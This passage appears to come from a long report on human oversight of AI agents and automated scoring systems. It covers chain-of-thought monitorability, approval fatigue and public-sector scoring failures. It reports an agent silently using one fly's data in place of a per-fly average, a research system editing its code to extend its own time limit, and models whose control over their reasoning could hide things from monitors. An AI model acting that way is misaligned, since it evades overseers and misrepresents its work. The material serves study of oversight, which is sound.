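The experiments in this section give mixed evidence for that last claim. "Okay, let's see" means almost nothing in English, yet it altered what DeepSeek-R1 wrote many sentences later. But when Hao and colleagues inserted an English sentence about avoiding Einstein, the models avoided Einstein, as a person reading it would expect. Ordinary meaning seems to be a fair guide to the effect of an explicit instruction or plan, but a much poorer guide to the effect of the small phrases that steer the text.

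Opinion at the companies has also shifted. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that reasoning text is often unfaithful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to deliberately control their reasoning text. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning text will have difficulty hiding something from a monitor.

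Later evidence is less reassuring. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has strong control over its reasoning text, which nobody knew when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. It based this on two admittedly imperfect measures, a model's control over its reasoning text and its ability to reason without it.

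The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, has come to a similar view. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that the opportunity to monitor models might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

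### What users get to see

The models in the reading test and the hint experiment were all open, so anyone could read their full reasoning text. Users of the main commercial models usually can't. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw text and showed users a model-written summary. Anthropic let people read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but introduced summaries with Claude 4 that May. Google also adopted summaries for Gemini in 2025. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their 2026 experiments because those models' reasoning isn't public.

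A setting can affect how much written reasoning there is to summarise. Google Cloud lets developers choose how much some Gemini models think. The lowest level uses as few tokens (the small units of text that models work in) as possible, which suits simple tasks and presumably costs less. Someone reviewing the output later may not know which level the developer chose, and a short summary could mean either that the case was easy or that the model hardly reasoned about it in writing.

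For a summary to reveal what influenced the answer, the reasoning text has to mention the influence and the summary has to keep the mention. The model at the end of Google's run mentioned about 64% of its shortcuts. If a summary kept four out of five of those mentions, its reader would learn of about 51% of the shortcuts. A summariser that aims for a short and tidy account might well drop an odd remark in the middle of a long text, even though a reviewer would most want to see that remark.

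Developers can still run monitors on the full reasoning when it is hidden from users, so the kind of oversight that Korbak and colleagues have in mind remains possible, but only for those with access to the full text. A hospital or bank that buys access to a closed model has to review its outputs using a summary of the reasoning, or whatever the model replies when asked for its reasons.

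## What changes when people oversee an AI agent's work instead of a single answer?

Someone who reviews a single answer has one output to judge and perhaps one explanation to read. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps with tools to reach a goal, so its reviewer has much more to follow.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests how well agents such as Claude Code do ordinary lab work. In one task, the goal is to label each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as stance (on the ground) or swing (in the air). A sensible plan is to calculate the leg's speed from its position, smooth out the noise, and label anything above a cutoff as swing, but only while the fly is walking. The agent's actions are running code and opening files. It also makes assumptions, such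 as that two files number the video frames in the same way. The final result is a set of labels and a plot.

That assumption about the frames can be false. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting will shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. If the leg switches between stance and swing every ten frames, one label in ten will be wrong, always at a switch, where nobody would see it on the plot. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, quickly checks such plots by looking at whether the lines for the left and right legs alternate, as the legs do when a fly walks. That catches gross errors, but the lines would still alternate after a one-frame shift.

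Finding the mistake is slow because a reviewer has to go back through the agent's steps. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to produce it, totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Even someone who read all of them might not learn why an agent chose a tool or changed strategy halfway. Asking the agent afterwards is unreliable because its explanation may not reflect its actual reasoning.

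### A right answer from one fly

Another task in the same laboratory was to compare how fast flies move when a small light is on and when it is off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. It returned a tidy file, and its figures fell within the range the team had set as correct. The team then checked its steps and found that the agent had used a single fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed.

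Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on. An agent that measures only the middle fly would correctly report the average as 5, but on the next video it might pick a fly far from the average. Even when the average is right, the shortcut hides how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know to judge whether the light has any real effect. Accepting the number would not be overreliance, because the number is correct. But a reviewer who accepted it would misunderstand how the agent got it and would trust the agent's next analysis too much.

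The team had advantages that most reviewers lack. They already knew the right answer, and inspecting the agent's work was their job. The case shows that such shortcuts happen, but Passi and Singh give no error rates, so it is unclear how often.

From the fieldwork, they conclude that a person can oversee an agent effectively only under four conditions:

- Knowledge: the user understands what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
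- Observation: the user can see and interpret the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- Control: the user can limit what the agent does, for example which files it may open.
- Intervention: the user can step in before a small failure grows.

Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button would not have helped with the fly data, because nothing about the run gave anyone a reason to press it. Control can also fail. In 2024 Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, and when experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Passi and Singh found that developers mostly offer ways to intervene, plus some control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

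### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A biologist who found the relevant step in either fly task could say that the agent had gone wrong. But agents also make choices that have no single right answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the work while the expert makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption.

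*现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, describes an experiment in which fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. All had passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing causes another. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative whose members could sign up for an advisory service. About 40% of members had enrolled, and the board wanted to expand the service only if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%. The board did not define productivity, and the analysts had to make four choices before they could give an estimate.

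| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrolment, relative to other farms | Enrolled against other farms, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

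Both options for each choice were defensible, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. For each analyst, a separate coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favour expanding or discontinuing the service in the final recommendation.

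On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Being selected by the coin flip therefore raised an option's chance of being chosen by 72 points, from about 14% to 86%. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 points more often than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss moderate differences.

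The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference made an option 17 percentage points more likely to be recommended (p = 0.069), meaning a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the preference had no effect. But the earlier choices had already shaped the estimate on which analysts based their advice, so an analyst could ignore the agent's final advice and still be influenced by its randomly assigned preferences. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

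Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, which guards against picking whichever analysis gives the best result. However, they did so only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which would be hard to produce by adjusting the analysis, but it is a better reason to doubt borderline results such as the 17-point one.

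Eleven more analysts chose to do the task without the AI. About 55% of their analyses (6 of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% (3 of 50) among analysts who used the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. The gap in flaws is too large to be explained by chance, but because the analysts chose whether to use the agent, the groups may have differed in skill or care from the start.

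Delegating more work to an agent may increase the risk of invalid results. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data science hiring test from a major US company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts completed less of the test, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output.

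### What the analysts could not see

The agent in Anthropic's trial influenced people by arguing for one option, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. It did not deceive anyone about the data, but the analysts could not see that it would have favoured the other option if the coin had landed differently.

This matters because a knowledgeable colleague's preference is normally some evidence in itself. How much evidence depends on how much likelier the colleague is to favour an option when it is the better one. For the agent, leaving aside the cases where clear data could change its mind, that ratio was

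$$\frac{P(\text{agent favours A} \mid \text{A is better})}{P(\text{agent favours A} \mid \text{B is better})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 1$$

A ratio of 1 means the preference should not have influenced anyone. The agent's arguments might still have been good, and an analyst could reasonably weigh them. But they were one-sided, and for 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

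No participant suspected that the researchers had set the agent's preferences. But the trial had no group that knew about the coin flips, so it cannot show that people deferred because the researchers' role was hidden. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and for 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before they had taken a side. Someone with no strong view may sensibly accept a defensible suggestion.

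When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These answers resemble the errors in *The AI Memory Gap*, where people forgot which ideas had come from a chatbot, but they are weaker evidence of forgetting. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. A person who has to defend measuring yield per hectare will naturally give reasons for it and may not think to say who suggested them. The ownership ratings are more direct evidence, although an analyst who heard an argument and agreed with it could reasonably call the conclusion partly their own.

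People also misjudge what influenced them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. Estate agents relied on those prices as heavily as students did, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

In an organisation, a written justification can look like an independent judgment when it is mostly the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries about analyses that look sound but depend on judgment calls their writers barely considered. A senior reviewer who searches such a report for mistakes will find none, because both options in each judgment call were defensible.

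### Approving without looking

Users of AI agents face a stream of small requests for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where users stop reading the requests closely and just approve them. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

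The share of dangerous requests that people block is a better test of their care than their overall approval rate, because approving 97% of requests is right if 97 in 100 are harmless. The developer website Hyrax reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over time.

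The decline could mean that the testers got worse at recognising danger, or that they became more willing to approve any command. If they approved 97% of safe commands throughout, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, $d'$, fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If they instead approved 97% of safe commands early on and 99.5% later, that ability did not change, and only their threshold for approval dropped. The reported figures are not enough to tell which happened, and neither explanation would show that opacity caused the decline.

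Anthropic gave its 97% figure when it was making the automatic classifier the default for many users, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. A company has little reason to exaggerate how poorly its customers supervise its product unless it is selling a replacement for that supervision.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. Plans may also give people more to disagree with, since someone can reject a safe plan because they want something else. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The agent with the fly data, for example, skipped the average for each fly even though it was in the plan.

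Some users change how they supervise instead of supervising less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent before it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users are watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

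That may well be true of programmers who know what a good run looks like, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". (Passi also co-wrote the Data & Society report, so the two are not independent.)

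They argue that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal, judge each action as an expert would, keep track of the plan and foresee what might go wrong. Few people can keep this up, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The agent also does the work that used to maintain their skills. Bainbridge saw the same problem in plant operators. Beginners may never acquire those skills.

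Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those summaries then make the next review more superficial. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this loop in a working agent. It also depends on developers trusting the approvals, when they could instead check a sample of the approved work.

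There is more evidence for the claim about lost skills, though it doesn't come from studies of agents. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by weaker participants choosing to use the AI.

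Adults do not forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so giving up sooner looks more like a change in effort or expectations, which is how Liu and colleagues explain the loss of persistence. That change might pass quickly. The trials also measured how well people worked alone, not how well they found faults in someone else's work, which is a reviewer's job. Research by Anthropic found that people who know the subject of a project succeed more often with Claude Code and recover from errors more easily. If so, losing that knowledge would make experts' work with agents worse, but it is unclear whether months or years of such work cause them to lose it.

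Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that a user has to authorise as the work goes on. This difference makes adapting harder but does not rule it out. Experienced users approve less and interrupt more, which may be an early sign of adaptation.

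Users of a transparent agent could also fall out of practice, but opacity makes the effects worse, because a user who has lost track of the work cannot easily catch up by reading thousands of words of messages.

### If agents made fewer mistakes

An obvious reply to all this is that better agents will leave less for people to catch. Passi and Singh answer that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee, since their users become complacent. Both can be true, and what matters is how many errors get through. If the agent is wrong with probability $p$ and the reviewer catches a share $q$ of its errors, then

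$$\text{share of tasks with an uncaught error} = p\,(1-q)$$

Suppose an agent is wrong on 5% of tasks and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Then 2% of tasks end with an uncaught error. An agent that is wrong on only 1% of tasks would leave fewer uncaught errors even if the reviewer stopped checking. But if the error rate falls only to 2.5%, and complacency cuts the share of errors the reviewer catches to below 20%, more errors get through than before.

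A large enough improvement in an agent's work outweighs any amount of complacency, and there is some evidence of large improvements. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The doubled success rate makes it less likely that people intervened less because they were paying less attention. But progress isn't uniform. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues in which training models to reason better made them more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

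As agents improve, people may also give them longer tasks. If each step is right 99% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, a 50-step task has about a 61% chance of containing no error. At 99.9% per step, that chance rises to 95%, but it falls back to 61% if the task grows to 500 steps. Agents correct some of their own mistakes, so the real chances should be higher. In Claude Code, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

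Fewer errors would not change the judgment calls in Anthropic's trial, since neither option was an error. Agents also favour some options without being told to. Without such instructions, the agent that Herdagdelen and colleagues ran picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose an agent like this always favours the same one of two options, and analysts follow it 86% of the time. Three analysts working separately would then all make the same choice about 64% of the time, compared with 25% if each chose at random. The real figure may be lower, because an agent without instructions might argue less strongly for its option. But a board that received three matching reports could reasonably think that three experts had reached the same view independently, unless it knew that all three had used the same agent.

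## What happened when officials reviewed scores they could not explain?

Governments asked staff to review computer-generated scores years before anyone asked them to supervise an AI agent. Most of the tools were simple, and some people would call them statistics rather than AI, but staff often could not see why a person had scored high or low. Unlike the experiments, the records cover real decisions over several years. However, nobody set these systems up to isolate the effect of opacity, so it is hard to separate from the effects of workload, bad data and pressure from superiors.

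### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to choose which claims for childcare benefit its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how it worked. The model learned from past correct and incorrect claims. It compared each new claim with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Each month, staff received the 100 claims with the highest scores.

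Staff could see the claim but not which indicators had raised its score. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1, and the director of the benefits department said that not being Dutch raised the risk.

Staff could hold back payment and ask the family for documents. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they could also label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small, and a missing signature was enough for the authority to reclaim everything the family had received. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Tens of thousands of people suffered from these policies, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over them in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to the news site Computable.

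The score measured how closely a claim resembled earlier claims that contained errors. The director said the aim was to catch mistakes early, so that families would not face large repayments later. An official who didn't know why the computer had picked a claim could easily have taken the selection as a sign of fraud, though nobody recorded what staff believed. Officials' mistakes could also have made the model worse. If an official judged a correct claim to be incorrect and the authority added it to the training examples, similar families would have scored higher from then on.

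But opacity explains only part of the scandal. The rule on missing signatures would have been just as harsh if every score had come with a full list of reasons. Amnesty International also reports that the authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a motive to uphold weak accusations.

The model probably did not select most of the victims. At 100 claims a month, it would have picked about 7,000 claims between 2013 and 2018, but 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021. Officials chose some families themselves, for reasons they knew. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

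The tax authority dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018, saying it no longer improved predictions. The government later promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused.

### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

In many cases, Michigan removed the human reviewer. Its unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in October 2013. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructed the procedure from court documents and interviews with lawyers. MiDAS searched the records of employers and claimants and flagged people for possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that they might have had no reason to open, and gave them 10 days to reply. A letter charging them with fraud followed, and after a 30-day appeal period the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

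Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She had to report her income weekly, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the difference as fraud. She learned the details only at the end. A clerk who compared the two sets of figures might have cleared her in minutes.

The agency later reviewed roughly 50,000 fraud findings. The computer had made more than 20,000 of them alone, and staff had played some part in about 28,000, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that 93% of the fully automated findings were wrong. By then, the agency had reviewed about half of the findings that involved staff and reversed 44% of those it reviewed.

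The two sets of cases probably differed from the start, so human review may not have halved the error rate. If 93% of the flags sent to staff had also been wrong, and staff had upheld every correct one, they would have had to reject about 94% of the wrong flags to bring the error rate down to 44%. Producing 28,000 findings would then have taken about 224,000 flags, but Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports only 53,633 flagged cases.

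The staff involved still let through thousands of false accusations, perhaps partly because of their workload and poor data. Government Technology reports that MiDAS re-examined cases from as early as 2007, and that old cases made up a third of the agency's workload in 2014. These cases were harder to handle, partly because the agency had converted their data from an earlier system. The exact process was still not public in 2020, so it is unclear how much staff could see about why a case was flagged.

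The University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the agency had used that figure for everyone whose case was under review. If the rest of the staff-assisted findings had the same error rate as the first half, about 31,000 of the findings were wrong.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and now leaves them to trained staff. Victims waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. According to the agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), it was designing a new claims system that it expected to have fully working in 2025.

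### Domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, police answer a set of questions about her case, and a tool called VioGén turns the answers into a risk level. The level determines how much protection she gets. At the lowest levels, officers only check on her discreetly from time to time. Officers can raise the level if they think she is in more danger than it indicates.

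The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how the VioGén algorithm rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept VioGén's automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure. Like the high approval rates for AI agents' requests, this figure alone can't show how carefully officers checked. Suppose the rating is too low for 8 women in every 100, and officers raise 5 ratings and leave the other 95 unchanged. They could be helping 5 of those 8 women, but if they picked the 5 at random, they would usually help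 none.

The psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that it was a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to the answers most closely linked to repeat violence, but he would not disclose the formula. Officers have usually spoken to the woman and filled in the answers, but they can't tell how much each answer counted. An officer worried about a particular threat doesn't know whether the rating already reflects it or gives it little weight.

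Workload may matter more. According to Eticas' findings, which the AI Incident Database reposted, officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked. Raising it commits the police to providing more protection, so an overstretched station has a practical reason not to raise it.

From 2018, Eticas offered the interior ministry a free and confidential internal audit, but the ministry did not take it up. Eticas then studied VioGén from outside, partly by interviewing women who had been through the process. In 2024, The Star found that police still depended heavily on the tool and that it had reduced repeat attacks overall.

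### Child welfare in Allegheny County

Officials don't always defer to a score. At the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, without reasons. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

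Some of these scores were wrong because a fault gave the model incorrect inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Visits to the families supported these choices. Social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the others.

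If a fifth of the mandatory labels were mistaken, staff followed about 68% of the correct labels and 57% of the mistaken ones, so they distinguished between the two only weakly (a discrimination, $d'$, of 0.3). A label counts as correct here if the tool would have given the same label with the right inputs, so even a correct label could still have been wrong about the child.

The study also does not show that staff noticed the fault. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still held the correct history, so they could reach a sound decision without knowing that the score was wrong. These staff had learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether newer staff would do as well. The researchers are also unsure whether an explanation would have helped. Staff might have spotted the false zeros in a list of inputs, or they might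 have decided from the list that they didn't need to open the records. The county has since fixed the fault.

### Probation advice in the Netherlands

Dutch probation officers used faulty scores from a tool called OxRec for about seven years. OxRec uses 13 characteristics to estimate the chance that a suspect or offender will commit another crime within two years, and officers consider the result when they advise prosecutors and courts. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026 by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that the probation service's software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners in 2018. The weight for drug problems was also wrong (0.512 instead of 0.571), and the software treated everyone as free of severe mental illness.

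The inspectorate estimates that these and other flaws changed the risk category for general reoffending in about 21% of cases. The category was too low in about 14% and too high in about 7%. For violent reoffending, the flaws changed the category in about 6% of cases. These figures come from a simulation of every possible combination of answers, so the share among real suspects could be quite different.

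Officers saw a percentage and a label of low, medium or high risk, but not how much each factor had contributed. Researchers had published the formula, and it was simple enough that someone with a calculator could have checked a few scores and perhaps discovered the swap. But officers had no reason to check, and their sense of a client was unlikely to reveal the error. For general reoffending, the estimates were off by an average of 5 or 6 percentage points, and an officer who saw 34% instead of 39% would see nothing obviously wrong. In Allegheny County, by contrast, some scores were more than 12 points too low on a 20-point scale, and families' records contradicted them.

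The probation service's training material said that OxRec should only support an officer's judgment, and that officers could depart from it if they gave reasons. But an internal podcast told officers that without OxRec their judgment was no better than tossing a coin. Such a message makes people more willing to accept a score but doesn't help them recognise a bad one. OxRec was not especially accurate. In a test on Dutch data, it ranked a person who reoffended above one who didn't about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

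The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. Officers will meanwhile rely on measures such as having a colleague check their advice, according to the government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The service wants to bring OxRec back after making improvements. The case has also started a legal argument about whether such a simple statistical tool counts as AI under EU law. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) discusses this question.

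### How much of the harm came from opacity?

The records allow only a rough judgment, which the table gives for each case.

| Case | What staff could check besides the score | What the reasons might have revealed | What they would not have fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | The family's claim and documents | The use of nationality | Harsh rules and pressure to recover money |
| MiDAS | Unclear, and often no one checked | Mismatched pay records | The backlog and automatic penalties |
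| VioGén | The woman's own account | Which answers had counted most | A shortage of time and protection |
| Allegheny County | The call and the family's records | False zeros in the inputs | The uncertainty of predicting harm |
| OxRec | Interviews and the case file | The swapped formulas | Old Swedish data behind the model |

Allegheny County is the strongest evidence that staff can avoid bad decisions even when the reasons for a score are hidden, provided they have good information about the case, know how to use it and are allowed to disagree with the score. But they could not easily find a fault in the tool itself, and the same is true of OxRec and the nationality indicator. A case file can show that one family's score looks wrong, but someone has to see the calculation, or compare many cases, to tell that a formula is wrong for everyone. Opacity probably did the most harm by letting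 such faults last for years.

The lack of explanation also kept the people best placed to correct a mistake from doing so. The woman in Michigan could have explained her pay dates at once if someone had told her what the problem was. Dutch parents could have supplied a missing document if the tax authority had said which one it wanted. Such cases have since prompted laws that entitle people to information about automated decisions, but this information helps only if someone with the time and power to change the decision considers their response.

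### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the person closest to it, such as a reviewer, can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

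OxRec created the conditions for this. Officers put their names to advice that drew on a faulty formula they couldn't see, and inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published court judgments. In its response, the government acknowledges the problem by saying that officers should not have to answer for using the tool. It is less clear whether a Spanish officer who leaves a low rating unchanged deserves blame. Some blame would be fair if the woman had described obvious danger, because the officer had the information and the power to raise the rating, but not if only a better formula could have picked up the warning signs.

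In the Dutch benefits scandal and in Michigan, the most visible penalties fell on institutions and their leaders. The Dutch cabinet resigned, a Dutch minister was fined, and Michigan paid a settlement. Elish's idea therefore describes a risk that reviewers face, not something that happens whenever a system fails.

Involving a person can also protect a system even when nobody blames that person. The Dutch state secretary regretted the errors in OxRec, but said it was impossible to establish whether they had changed any advice, because every piece of advice rested on a human judgment that nobody could reconstruct. The Dutch government therefore cannot say how many people received the wrong advice, or whether anyone went to prison because of it, whereas Michigan could count the false findings that its computer had made alone.

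## Can checking the result replace understanding the reasoning?

Checking a result can be much easier than producing it, as with a path through a maze or a score from OxRec's published formula. If the check is easy and reliable enough, the system's opacity may not matter.

How reliable the check has to be depends on how often the system is wrong. Let $a$ be the share of outputs that are right and $q$ the chance that the check catches a wrong one. If the check passes every right output, then

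$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)(1-q)}$$

Suppose a model attempts a hard proof many times and only one attempt in 100 is right. If a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong attempts, an attempt that passes has a 2.5% chance of being right. Catching 99% raises this to 50%, and catching 99.99% raises it to 99%. If the check never lets an error through, every proof that passes is right, however bad the model is. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes this argument for computer-checked proofs. It doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

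### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, with no accompanying paper. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

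People can know that a formal proof is correct without reading all of it. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean's core is a small program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if those rules allow it. Similarly, a person can confirm that every move in a chess game was legal without knowing why the winner played as they did.

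Writing formal proofs used to be the laborious part. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers certified the Riemann proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps. The volunteers then ran that file through Lean's kernel and several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an unproved assumption anywhere in its 175,187 files.

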